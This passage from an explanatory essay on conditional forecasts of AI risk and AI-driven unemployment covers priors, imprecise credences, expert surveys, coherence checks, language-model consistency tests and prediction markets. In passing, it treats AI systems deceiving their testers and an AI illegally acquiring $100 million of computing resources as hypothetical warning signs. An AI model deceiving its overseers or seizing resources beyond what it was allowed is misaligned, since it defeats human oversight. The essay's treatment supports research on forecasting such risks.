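The same 2026 essay makes a more general argument that would apply even to a carefully worded question. It calls a probability canonical if, given the available evidence, it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers have to agree on it given the observations of orbits. According to the essay, the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is not canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

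The argument treats a framework as a programming language. A theory's initial weight depends on the length of the shortest program that expresses it, and each additional bit halves the weight. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another. The essay illustrates this with two writers on AI risk. Nick Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Eliezer Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning in a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality". The theory that AI with the wrong goals will destroy us may be short in a language built around Yudkowsky's concepts but long in one built around Bostrom's.

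Evidence would normally correct such differences. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two theories are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other. If both theories predict uneventful years before a catastrophe, the ratio stays near 1 and those years barely change the odds. The essay calls this evidential screening.

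The essay defines evidential screening precisely, but it doesn't prove that the evidence about AI has this property. Whether it does depends on the theories being compared. Uneventful years are no evidence for or against a theory that places all the danger after the arrival of superintelligence. But if one theory gives a 5% risk of catastrophe every year and another gives 0.1%, then after 20 uneventful years the likelihood ratio favours the second theory by 0.980/0.358, or about 2.7. Theories about AI also predict smaller things, such as how often systems deceive the people testing them.

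The essay argues that a forecaster's overall estimate can depend heavily on the language even if she averages over many theories, because changing the language can change the weights of whole groups of theories. Suppose high-risk theories give a 90% chance of catastrophe and low-risk theories give 5%. If one language favours the high-risk group by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1, and another favours the low-risk group by as much, the two averages are 89.9% and 5.1%. If the advantage is only one bit each way, they are 61.7% and 33.3%. The essay proves that the difficulty of translating one framework into the other limits the gap between the averages, but it doesn't measure that difficulty for any real pair of frameworks.

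The essay also claims that new evidence may never bring the frameworks into agreement, because the same evidence often has opposite effects in each, as with the software flaws. This fits poorly with a proof in the essay's appendix, which relies on the likelihood ratio between two fully specified theories being the same in every language, so that evidence shifts the odds between them by the same factor in both frameworks. Evidence can still have opposite effects when the frameworks' "high-risk" groups contain different mixes of theories, but the essay doesn't show how often that happens.

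Its last step concerns definitions. A "permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that recovery never happens, which no finite record of events can establish. Any rule that classifies futures after a limited time will therefore get some wrong, and the essay shows that neither data nor computation can supply the information needed to reduce the error. This is a good objection to open-ended definitions, but it doesn't apply to extinction within five years of AGI, which is settled once the five years are over.

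Two careful people can have the same evidence and give very different forecasts without either making a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk offers some support for this. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

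Disagreement between frameworks doesn't make an individual's forecast indeterminate, though. Someone committed to one framework can have a base distribution that fixes her answer exactly, and she should report the framework with the answer. A panel can report the range across frameworks.

To narrow that range, the essay recommends looking for early events that both sides agree would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Both sides must also agree beforehand whether such an event would raise or lower their estimates. The advice is sensible, but progress may be slow, because even one of the best questions in the adversarial collaboration on extinction risk would have closed little of the gap.

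### Forecasters with no settled credences

A forecaster may be unable to choose between frameworks, or between routes. In the example of AGI by 2035, the risk was 30% after a race and 5% after a gradual build-up. If a forecaster can say only that the race's share of the probability is between 20% and 80%, her conditional forecast ranges from 10% to 25%. She has an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

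An imprecise credence about the share differs from ordinary uncertainty because it gives her no weights for averaging the possible shares. If she instead thought every share from 20% to 80% equally likely, the average would be 50% and her forecast would be exactly 17.5%.

When she learns something, she updates every probability in the set separately, and the range can widen, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose AGI has arrived but she doesn't know how, and someone has tossed a fair coin out of her sight. Her credence in heads is exactly 50%. A reliable witness then tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if AGI came through a race. Her credence in heads must now match her credence in a race, so it runs from 20% to 80%. The range would have been the same if the witness had said "a gradual build-up" instead of "a race".

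So she knows before the witness speaks that either message will replace her precise 50% with a wide range. Critics of imprecise credences find this absurd, since information should not predictably leave people less sure. Defenders reply that the message connects the coin to something on which she has no settled view, so she should no longer have one about the coin. Organisers of repeated surveys should likewise expect that a respondent's range may widen after important news, because the news would have different implications in a race than in a gradual build-up, and she hasn't settled how likely each is.

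Some risk analysts prefer alternatives to ordinary probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. An ordinary probability estimate might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

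Lohn records such a state as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty in the outcome, certainty against it, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. A 25% chance of extinction could therefore come from (0.25, 0.75, 0), which has no ignorance, or from (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which is almost all ignorance. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would instead give 49.9% for the second state, so its 25% depends almost entirely on the choice of formula.

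The measures are also hard to combine across experts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief than probability because they have had less practice.

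The brief's practical advice doesn't depend on those rules. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Lohn's examples concern the unconditional chance of catastrophe, but an organiser could ask the same questions about its chance given some condition. The answers would help distinguish a respondent who has good reasons for saying 25% from one who has almost none.

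### Why ask for a single number anyway

Someone who claims to have only a range of probabilities for an outcome can still choose between bets. Suppose she must choose between $100 if the outcome happens and $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, with both bets called off if the condition fails. She will prefer the bag if 90 of the balls are red, and probably the outcome if only one is. She will switch somewhere in between, and the share of red balls at which she switches is a probability for the outcome given the condition. People who have to act reveal something similar, because a legislator must vote for or against a pause whether or not her credences are precise.

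Refusing to settle on a number can also cost money. Suppose the forecaster with the 20% to 80% range is offered two bets. The first wins her $15 if AGI came through a race and loses her $10 if through a gradual build-up, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees her $5. But across her range, each bet's expected value runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $10, so she may feel entitled to refuse them one at a time. Someone with a precise credence would always accept at least one.

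She can reply that, if she knows both bets are coming, she should compare whole plans, and taking both is better than refusing both on every probability in her set. The argument therefore rules out only a careless way of using ranges. The ball test shows that an organiser can always get a number, but not that the respondent had that number before anyone asked. She might switch at 12 balls on Monday and 21 on Thursday without having learned anything. The organiser can easily check for this by asking the question twice, some time apart and in different words.

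Superforecasters' records are better evidence for single numbers. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would. Philip Tetlock, who studied such forecasts for 20 years, argues that forecasters could still compare the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call subjective probabilities of AI extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers", accept that track records have been invaluable for judging geopolitical forecasters. If superforecasters were choosing arbitrarily from wide ranges, they could hardly stay more accurate than other people over many questions. So a forecaster can evidently know more than she can explain, and an organiser who accepts only a range may lose that knowledge.

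The record shows this for questions that resolve fairly soon and resemble earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that records reveal almost nothing about skill with rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different questions, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better one would score higher. If they answered the same questions, it would take about 100,000, which is still far more than any real record contains. These numbers assume the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The problem is much less serious for a conditional forecast of 15% than for an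 extinction forecast of 0.1%, provided that conditions of that kind come true often enough to build a record.

Ranges also have the practical disadvantage of being hard to score. A forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" is never wrong, so a scoring rule for ranges has to penalise width, and someone has to decide by how much. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, the usual rules assume that a forecaster's true belief is a single value. This is a good reason to collect a number, but it isn't evidence that her beliefs contain one. The forecaster whose range is 10% to 25% can enter 17.5% for scoring, as long as the organiser also publishes the range and explains that it comes from an unsettled split between a race and a gradual build-up.

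## Asking experts and checking their answers

People easily contradict themselves when they give several related probabilities, even about a condition that an organiser has chosen well. An organiser can catch many of the contradictions by working in this order:

1. State whether respondents should suppose that they learn the condition is true or that something from outside makes it true.
2. Give the condition and the outcome a date, a definition and someone to judge them.
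3. Ask for P(C), P(Y), P(Y|C) and P(Y|not C).
4. Ask respondents how the condition came true in the futures they had in mind.
5. Check the four numbers against one another.
6. Return any that conflict, explain the conflict, and let the respondent decide which number to change.

The wording comes first because no later arithmetic can repair it.

### Repairing a question

An organiser at a fund that pays unemployment benefits might ask experts, "If powerful AI arrives soon, will there be mass unemployment?" The fund wants to know how much to hold in reserve once it learns that powerful AI has arrived. It doesn't control AI, so it needs the indicative reading, and the organiser rewords "if powerful AI arrives" as "suppose you learn that powerful AI has arrived".

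The next terms to define are "powerful" and "soon". A single measurable capability is easier to judge than a whole scenario. A suitable one, from the moderate scenario in the economists' survey, is the ability to do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days or less. The organiser can turn this into a test on a fixed sample of jobs, with a pass mark of 90% and a deadline at the end of 2030.

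"Mass unemployment" could mean an official unemployment rate above 10%. That rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it misses anyone who has given up. If the organiser cares about them too, she should ask about the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The fund pays only people who are looking, so the unemployment rate will do. The repaired question reads:

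"Suppose you learn on 1 January 2031 that an AI system on public sale has completed at least 90% of a fixed sample of freelance software jobs, for no more than a programmer would charge. Each job would take an experienced programmer up to five days. You learn nothing else. How likely is the US unemployment rate to average more than 10% in 2032?"

The new question is narrower because it covers only software, so a reader who was worried about robots will learn little from the answers. But ten people who answer it will all have the same condition in mind.

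### The ceiling on a conditional forecast

Suppose a respondent gives the condition a probability of 60% and unemployment above 10% an overall probability of 5%. She puts the chance of unemployment that high at 15% if the condition holds and 2% if it doesn't.

Every future that contains both the condition and the outcome is a future that contains the outcome, so P(Y|C) × P(C) can't be larger than P(Y). Dividing by P(C) gives a ceiling:

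P(Y|C) ≤ P(Y) / P(C) = 0.05 / 0.60 = 8.3%

Her 15% is too high, because her 5% and 60% allow at most 8.3%. The total probability check also fails, because 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 is 9.8%, not 5%. To fix the first problem, she could lower the 15% to 8.3% or less, raise the 5% to at least 9%, or lower the 60% to no more than 33%.

Her answer about routes may show which number to change. Suppose she says that she was imagining AI that can do nearly all office work. She gives that a probability of only 20%, and 15% is her risk for that case. In the other 40% of futures that meet the condition, AI can do the software jobs but not most office work, and there she puts the risk at 3%. Her forecast for the condition as written is therefore

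0.15 × (20/60) + 0.03 × (40/60) = 7%

and the check now works: 0.07 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 5%. If the organiser had reported only that 15% was too high, the respondent might have cut it to 8% to get through the survey, and nobody would have found out that she had misread the condition.

An organiser who wants to save time may ask for only three of the four numbers, leaving out the risk if the condition fails. The ceiling on the risk if the condition holds still applies, but any answer below it passes. If a respondent gives an overall risk of 5%, a 60% chance that the condition holds, and an 8% risk if it does, her answers imply a risk of only 0.5% if the condition fails. This is because 60% of 8% accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the overall risk, leaving 0.2 points for the other 40% of cases. She might reject the 0.5% figure if she saw it, so the organiser should either ask for the fourth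 number or calculate it and show it to her.

### Finding informative conditions

A respondent can give four coherent numbers about a condition that hardly affects her view of the outcome. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find conditions that affect forecasts of the outcome more. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. The outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

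Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then brainstormed events that might happen by a date such as 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and raise the interviewee's estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of dated events with the probability of the outcome at the end of each branch.

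The team let an event qualify just by being a sign of danger, even if it wouldn't cause or contribute to extinction. The answers therefore follow the indicative reading, and a policymaker shouldn't treat the events as things to prevent.

Some of the method's problems appeared only when interviewers used it. The dates 2030, 2050 and 2070 didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so interviewers began letting people choose their own. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events with low probabilities. The interviewers also regretted not asking for the probability of each chosen event, because they needed it to apply the ceiling during the interview.

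Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them. One is whether AI systems will take away people's basic freedoms by 2030. It resolves positively if, for example, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

### Measuring the value of information

To compare the questions, McCaslin's team measured how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. In the notation used here, the value of information is

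VOI = P(C) × D(P(Y|C), P(Y)) + P(not C) × D(P(Y|not C), P(Y))

where D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probability doesn't change. Learning whether Y itself will happen has the highest possible VOI, −P(Y) ln P(Y) − P(not Y) ln P(not Y). Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about Y that she expects the answer to remove.

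The forecaster with 100 futures gave catastrophe a probability of 8% overall, 15% given AGI by 2040 and 3.3% otherwise. Her VOI for AGI by 2040 is 0.40 × 0.0270 + 0.60 × 0.0186, or 0.0220. The maximum possible VOI is 0.279, so she expects learning whether AGI arrives by 2040 to remove about 7.9% of her uncertainty. If another condition had a probability of 1% but would raise her forecast to 50%, the share would be 2.2%. Conditions with a fair chance of coming true therefore tend to score higher.

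Using the share also makes it easier to compare forecasters with very different starting points. The superforecasters in the study gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%. The ceiling prevents someone who starts at 0.25% from going above 2.5% after learning that an event she considered 10% likely has happened. The experts in the later survey started from an average of 16.8%, so they could raise their forecasts much further.

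Eight superforecasters gave forecasts on all 75 questions, spending at most a minute on each. The team used these forecasts mainly to choose questions for a longer survey, in which the same superforecasters were told to spend about 20 minutes on each question. If an answer broke the ceiling, the survey software prompted the respondent once to revise it, and the team followed up on any answers that remained incoherent.

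The superforecasters judged 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

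The comparison gives the interview method an advantage, because most of its questions reached the longer survey after a first round in which the same superforecasters judged how informative they were, whereas the team chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. However, the first round was a poor guide. It eliminated a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, which received the highest score of all, 6.3%, after the team put it back.

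Even with a ninefold advantage, the interview questions resolving in 2030 would remove, on average, only a little over 1% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues add that the best question scored well partly because of one person's strong opinion, and that for every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from it.

The experts and superforecasters also valued different questions. Learning that no AGI had passed certain tests of alignment by 2070, meaning roughly that it does what people want, would remove nearly 15% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. All these scores depend on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds. The team hopes to compare those predictions with how people actually change their minds when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

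### A survey with three scenarios

McCaslin's team looked for conditions that would change people's forecasts, while Karger's team chose three conditions in advance and asked many people about the same three. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger's team collected usable answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. The team reweighted the economists' answers because experienced and North American economists were underrepresented.

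The table shows each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century, with and without the assumption of rapid AI progress by 2030.

| | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
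| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The growth question asked for a "forecast assuming the rapid AI progress scenario", which could be read as indicative or causal. As in the LEAP survey, the scenario probabilities were about a panel's vote for the best-matching scenario, whereas the growth forecasts assumed the scenario itself. Before giving the probabilities, respondents read that an earlier panel had expected 22.3% of its members to choose rapid progress, which may have pulled some answers towards that figure.

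The instructions also covered cases where the question would stop making sense. If human economic activity ceased, for example, respondents were to enter −100% growth at the corresponding percentile. They gave only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so someone who thought this had a 5% chance would not have entered −100% anywhere. The growth forecasts therefore can't show whether respondents think such a catastrophe is unlikely or impossible.

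### Checking medians

The economists' median forecast for labour force participation at the start of 2030 was 61.0% overall, 61.5% under slow progress and 59.3% under rapid progress. Their average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. If m is the forecast under moderate progress, the total probability check gives

61.0 = 0.386 × 61.5 + 0.474 × m + 0.140 × 59.3

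so m is about 61.1%. That is a believable figure, since it lies between the other two and close to the slow one.

The check is only rough, because even a careful person's conditional medians don't have to average to her overall median. Suppose someone gives slow progress a 60% chance and is sure that participation would then be 61.5%. She gives rapid progress the other 40% and is sure that participation would then be 55%. Her overall median is 61.5%, because she gives that outcome a 60% chance, but the weighted average of her conditional medians is 58.9%. Her answers are still consistent, because the averaging rule applies to expected values and the survey asked for medians.

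Medians must still pass a weaker test. A person's overall median must lie between the lowest and highest of her scenario medians. Under every scenario, participation has less than a 50% chance of falling below any value smaller than the lowest median, so the overall chance is also less than 50%. The same reasoning applies to values above the highest median. An organiser can therefore reject an overall median outside this range without knowing the scenario probabilities.

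Karger's team used this range test to decide which answers to exclude. They first invited economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent to revise them, but did not contact members of the public. If a person's overall forecast for an outcome still lay outside the range, they dropped all of that person's forecasts for that outcome. Their chart of growth forecasts, which leaves out anyone with a missing year, includes 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The chart for participation includes 60 economists and 226 members of the public, which leaves out 44% of the public respondents.

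Some of the gap between the groups must exist because the experts had a chance to correct mistakes. Even so, an organiser who surveys the public on several scenarios should expect to lose a large part of the sample or pay for a second round of questions. The corrections and exclusions barely changed the experts' overall results. For example, the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

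The team also queried answers that were merely unusual, such as a forecast that AI would move an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of respondents expected. This can catch typing errors, but it differs from a coherence check, because a person can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent. The team told respondents they didn't have to change such answers. An organiser who queries unusual answers should keep the originals, in case people change them just to agree with the majority.

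The spread of a forecast can be incoherent even when the median isn't. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 40% chance and growth under it a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the rapid futures contribute at least 0.40 × 2.5², or 2.5, to her overall variance. If she gives growth an overall standard deviation of 1.5 points, her overall variance is only 2.25. The remaining futures would have to have a negative variance, which is impossible. When Karger's team fitted distributions to the economists' answers, between 11% and 21% failed this way, depending on the outcome and the year. Some of these failures may come from the shape of the fitted curves rather than the economists' beliefs.

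### Where the variance comes from

The team excluded those distributions before splitting the variance of the growth forecasts by source. To explain the method, they invented two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both are fairly sure how much growth each scenario would bring, so 89% of the variance in their combined forecasts comes from differences between the scenarios.

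In the economists' actual forecasts for 2030, the same share was only 5.1%. The invented case shows that the method can detect a large effect of the scenarios when there is one. The forecasts for participation in 2050 also suggest that the pace of AI isn't the main source of disagreement. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.2%.

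A simpler comparison also shows that economists who thought rapid AI progress was more likely did not expect more growth from it. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median chance expected growth of 3.3% by 2030 if it happened, while the rest expected 3.5%.

### Jobs lost to AI, and the effects of policies

Karger's team estimates that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. The team started from a labor force participation rate of 62% in February 2026. The surveyed economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. The team multiplied the difference of 4.2 percentage points by about 270 million people aged 16 and over to get about 11 million, then rounded down.

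The calculation treats the gap between two conditional forecasts as the effect of AI. The team warn in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap isn't "a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capabilities alone". For example, a long economic boom might pay for faster AI research and also keep more people in work. The gap would then understate the number of jobs AI itself destroys. People who quote the 10 million figure could easily miss this warning because it is in a footnote.

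The team handled cause and effect better in their questions about six policies. They specified the causal reading by telling respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the political or other conditions that might lead to its adoption. Without that instruction, a respondent who heard that the United States had introduced a job guarantee might have inferred that millions of people had lost their jobs, and so forecast low participation. The policy would then have looked harmful for the same reason the pause in AI training did.

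With the instruction, the median economist expected a job guarantee to raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, or by 2 points under rapid progress. The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 points in either case. Without assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected retraining support to raise participation by 0.5 points and annual growth by 0.1 points.

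The team separately asked the economists how likely the United States was to adopt each policy by the end of 2026. Their median estimates ranged from below 1% for the job guarantee and the basic income to 15% for a large federal AI programme.

### Parameters for risk models

People who build quantitative risk models also need conditional forecasts, but they use them as inputs. A model of bioterrorism might multiply the number of people who attempt an attack by the probability that an attempt succeeds, with and without help from AI. The estimate of how AI might raise the risk of epidemics caused by lone attackers depends on inputs like these.

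If a parameter describes the causal effect of AI, the modeller should ask experts how often the same attacker would succeed with and without it. Suppose skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time without AI and 25% with it, and unskilled attackers succeed 2% of the time without it and 10% with it. AI helps both groups. But if 90% of AI users are unskilled and 80% of non-users are skilled, users succeed 11.5% of the time and non-users 16.4%. Correct forecasts of success "if the attacker uses AI" and "if the attacker doesn't" would then make AI appear to reduce attackers' chances.

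The modeller can also ask each expert for the final risk directly, as the survey of biosecurity specialists did, and compare it with the risk the model calculates from that expert's own parameters. If the two differ widely, the expert can say whether she distrusts a parameter or thinks the model has left something out.

### Are language models coherent forecasters?

An organiser might also put the questions to a language model, which can answer hundreds of them for little money. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a test for conditional forecasts. The tester asks the model for P(C), P(Y|C) and P(Y and C), and the third should equal the product of the other two.

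Suppose a model gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 40%, catastrophe given AGI 15%, and both together 9%. These answers are incoherent because the first two multiply to 6%, not 9%. The test measures this incoherence by finding three coherent probabilities that would earn a better total score than the model's whatever happens. The larger the guaranteed gain, the greater the incoherence. If each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the conditional forecast is scored only if AGI arrives, the solution is 40.9%, 18.0% and 7.4%. These probabilities beat the model's by about 0.003 in each of the three possible outcomes: AGI with a catastrophe, AGI without one, and no AGI.

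The organiser could use the same calculation to suggest a correction to a human respondent, but shouldn't make the correction for her. The calculation spreads the correction over all three numbers, and she may be sure of two and have guessed the third.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models with a related method. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists whenever a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent. The researchers gave the models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the following days, putting each question in a separate session in the main tests. In one example, a model gave a small fall a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67%, although the first two add up to 78.33%. At those odds, someone could bet on each of the two parts and against the combination,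 with each bet paying $1 if it wins, and be certain to gain about 3.3 cents.

The most coherent model allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.2% of the amount staked, and the least coherent allowed 20%. The models' accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that the 2024 work on consistency checks found the same tendency. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that assigned 100% probability to every stock rising by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

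Two of their results raise concerns about conditional forecasts from language models. First, incoherence increased when they added questions about the joint probabilities of outcomes for two stocks or several days. A conditional forecast calculated with the ratio formula needs a joint probability. Second, coherence depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. Instructions to start from the past frequency of each outcome made the answers less coherent, but supplying those frequencies made them more coherent.

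Their questions concerned stock returns over at most four days and did not ask directly for conditional probabilities. Models may do better or worse on a question about AI and unemployment in 2032. An organiser can test this by asking for P(C), P(Y|C) and P(Y and C) in separate sessions, then repeating all three with irrelevant parts of the prompt changed.

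## Scoring and betting on conditional forecasts

A respondent can pass every coherence check and still forecast badly, so an organiser also has to compare the respondent's answers with what happens. The organiser can do this for a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, because Lewis's triviality result rules out scoring it as an ordinary forecast about an "if" statement.

Bruno de Finetti counted "If C, Y" as true when C and Y both hold, false when C holds and Y doesn't, and void when C fails. Forecasting sites and betting markets treat conditional questions the same way.

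### Conditional pairs

Metaculus (2023) introduced the conditional pair, which links two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" and a "child". Forecasters answer the child question twice, once supposing that the parent resolves Yes and once supposing that it resolves No. In one early pair, the parent was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the search engine market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave a fall below $1 trillion a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

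Suppose Bing falls short and Alphabet's value drops anyway. Metaculus then scores the 44% like any other forecast on a question that resolved Yes, and voids the 56%. One common scoring rule, the quadratic penalty, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Under that rule, the penalty for the 44% would be (1 − 0.44)², or about 0.31. The other branch would carry no penalty, even if a forecaster had entered 99% without thinking.

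The parent and child are also ordinary questions on the site, so anyone can apply the total probability check to the four forecasts. The pairs follow the indicative reading, since Metaculus welcomes questions where a third factor drives both events. Metaculus also hopes the pairs will help people understand the impact of policy decisions, but that would require the causal reading.

### The fair price of a called-off bet

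In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. A called-off bet adds a refund. The buyer pays p for a ticket that pays $1 if C and Y both happen and nothing if C happens without Y. If C fails, she gets her p back. Her expected gain is

P(Y and C) × (1 − p) − P(C and not Y) × p + P(not C) × 0 = P(Y and C) − p × P(C)

The bet is fair when this is zero, so

p = P(Y and C) / P(C) = P(Y|C)

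In the earlier example of 100 futures, the fair price is 15 cents. The buyer gains 85 cents in each of 6 futures and loses 15 cents in each of 34, so gains and losses both total $5.10. The other 60 futures don't affect the price.

Someone whose price differs from the ratio can face a guaranteed loss. Suppose the forecaster would pay 20 cents for the called-off ticket, but gives "AGI and catastrophe" a probability of 6% and "no AGI" a probability of 60%. An opponent sells her the called-off ticket for 20 cents. He buys from her a ticket on "AGI and catastrophe" for 6 cents and a fifth of a ticket on "no AGI" for 12 cents. The tickets he buys cover the $1 or the 20-cent refund he may owe her, so he keeps 2 cents whatever happens.

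The economist Robin Hanson avoids the refund in *Conditional Markets*. Traders exchange tickets that pay $1 if troops move and war follows for tickets that pay $1 if troops move. The exchange rate is the probability of war given that troops move. In the AGI example, a 6-cent ticket on "AGI and catastrophe" would trade for 0.15 of a 40-cent ticket on AGI.

### Unlikely conditions and distant dates

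Voiding keeps the honest answer optimal but reduces the reward for finding it. If a forecaster's real conditional probability is P(Y|C) and she enters q, the quadratic penalty she should expect rises by

P(C) × (q − P(Y|C))²

Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 for each point of penalty avoided, and a day's research would correct an error of 10 percentage points. The research is worth $10 if the condition comes true. Its expected value is $4 if the condition has a 40% chance, and one cent if the chance is 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who wants attention can therefore give a startling forecast for an unlikely condition at almost no risk. The sponsor could multiply the payments by 1,000 to restore the incentive, but might then owe a single forecaster as much as $1 million.

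In a market, traders also give up the interest on their money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the play-money prediction site Manifold, gives the example of a bet that resolves in 2030 and has a 50% chance of being void. The ticket costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks it should cost 80. The newsletter argues that she would do better with a savings account at 4%. Her expected return on the bet is actually 30%, compared with about 22% from five years of savings, but she takes a large risk to earn the difference.

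The argument is much stronger for AI questions. A called-off ticket might cost 15 cents, resolve in 24 years and have a 40% chance of its condition coming true. Savings at 4% interest would multiply by 2.6 in that time, but a trader who thinks the right price is 30 cents expects the ticket to multiply her money by only 1.4. Buying it would beat saving only if she thought the right price was above about 74 cents. Betting against the outcome costs 85 cents and returns at most $1, so traders who think 15% is far too high also have no reason to correct it. Over 74 years, savings would grow 18-fold, while even a winning 15-cent ticket would return less than 7 times its price.

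A market can remove this problem by investing the stakes and passing on the return. This doesn't help with questions about human extinction, because nobody who bets on extinction can collect. Traders may also buy a ticket to resell in a year, but then they are betting on what other traders will think.

### When the condition is a decision

Hanson wanted conditional markets to guide decisions. A board deciding whether to fire its chief executive could compare the company's expected share price under each choice. He called the government version of this idea futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and officials adopt whichever policy the markets favour.

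The blogger Dynomight (2022) argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional market prices reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause, so conditioning on a decision differs from intervening to make it. In 2022, traders on a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine. Other markets gave the declaration a 5% chance and a launch a 6% chance overall, so the implied risk without a declaration was (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18)/0.95, or 5.4%. Dynomight thinks the likeliest explanation for the gap is that a no-fly zone would lead to escalation, but part of it could exist because leaders who would declare one are probably aggressive in other ways.

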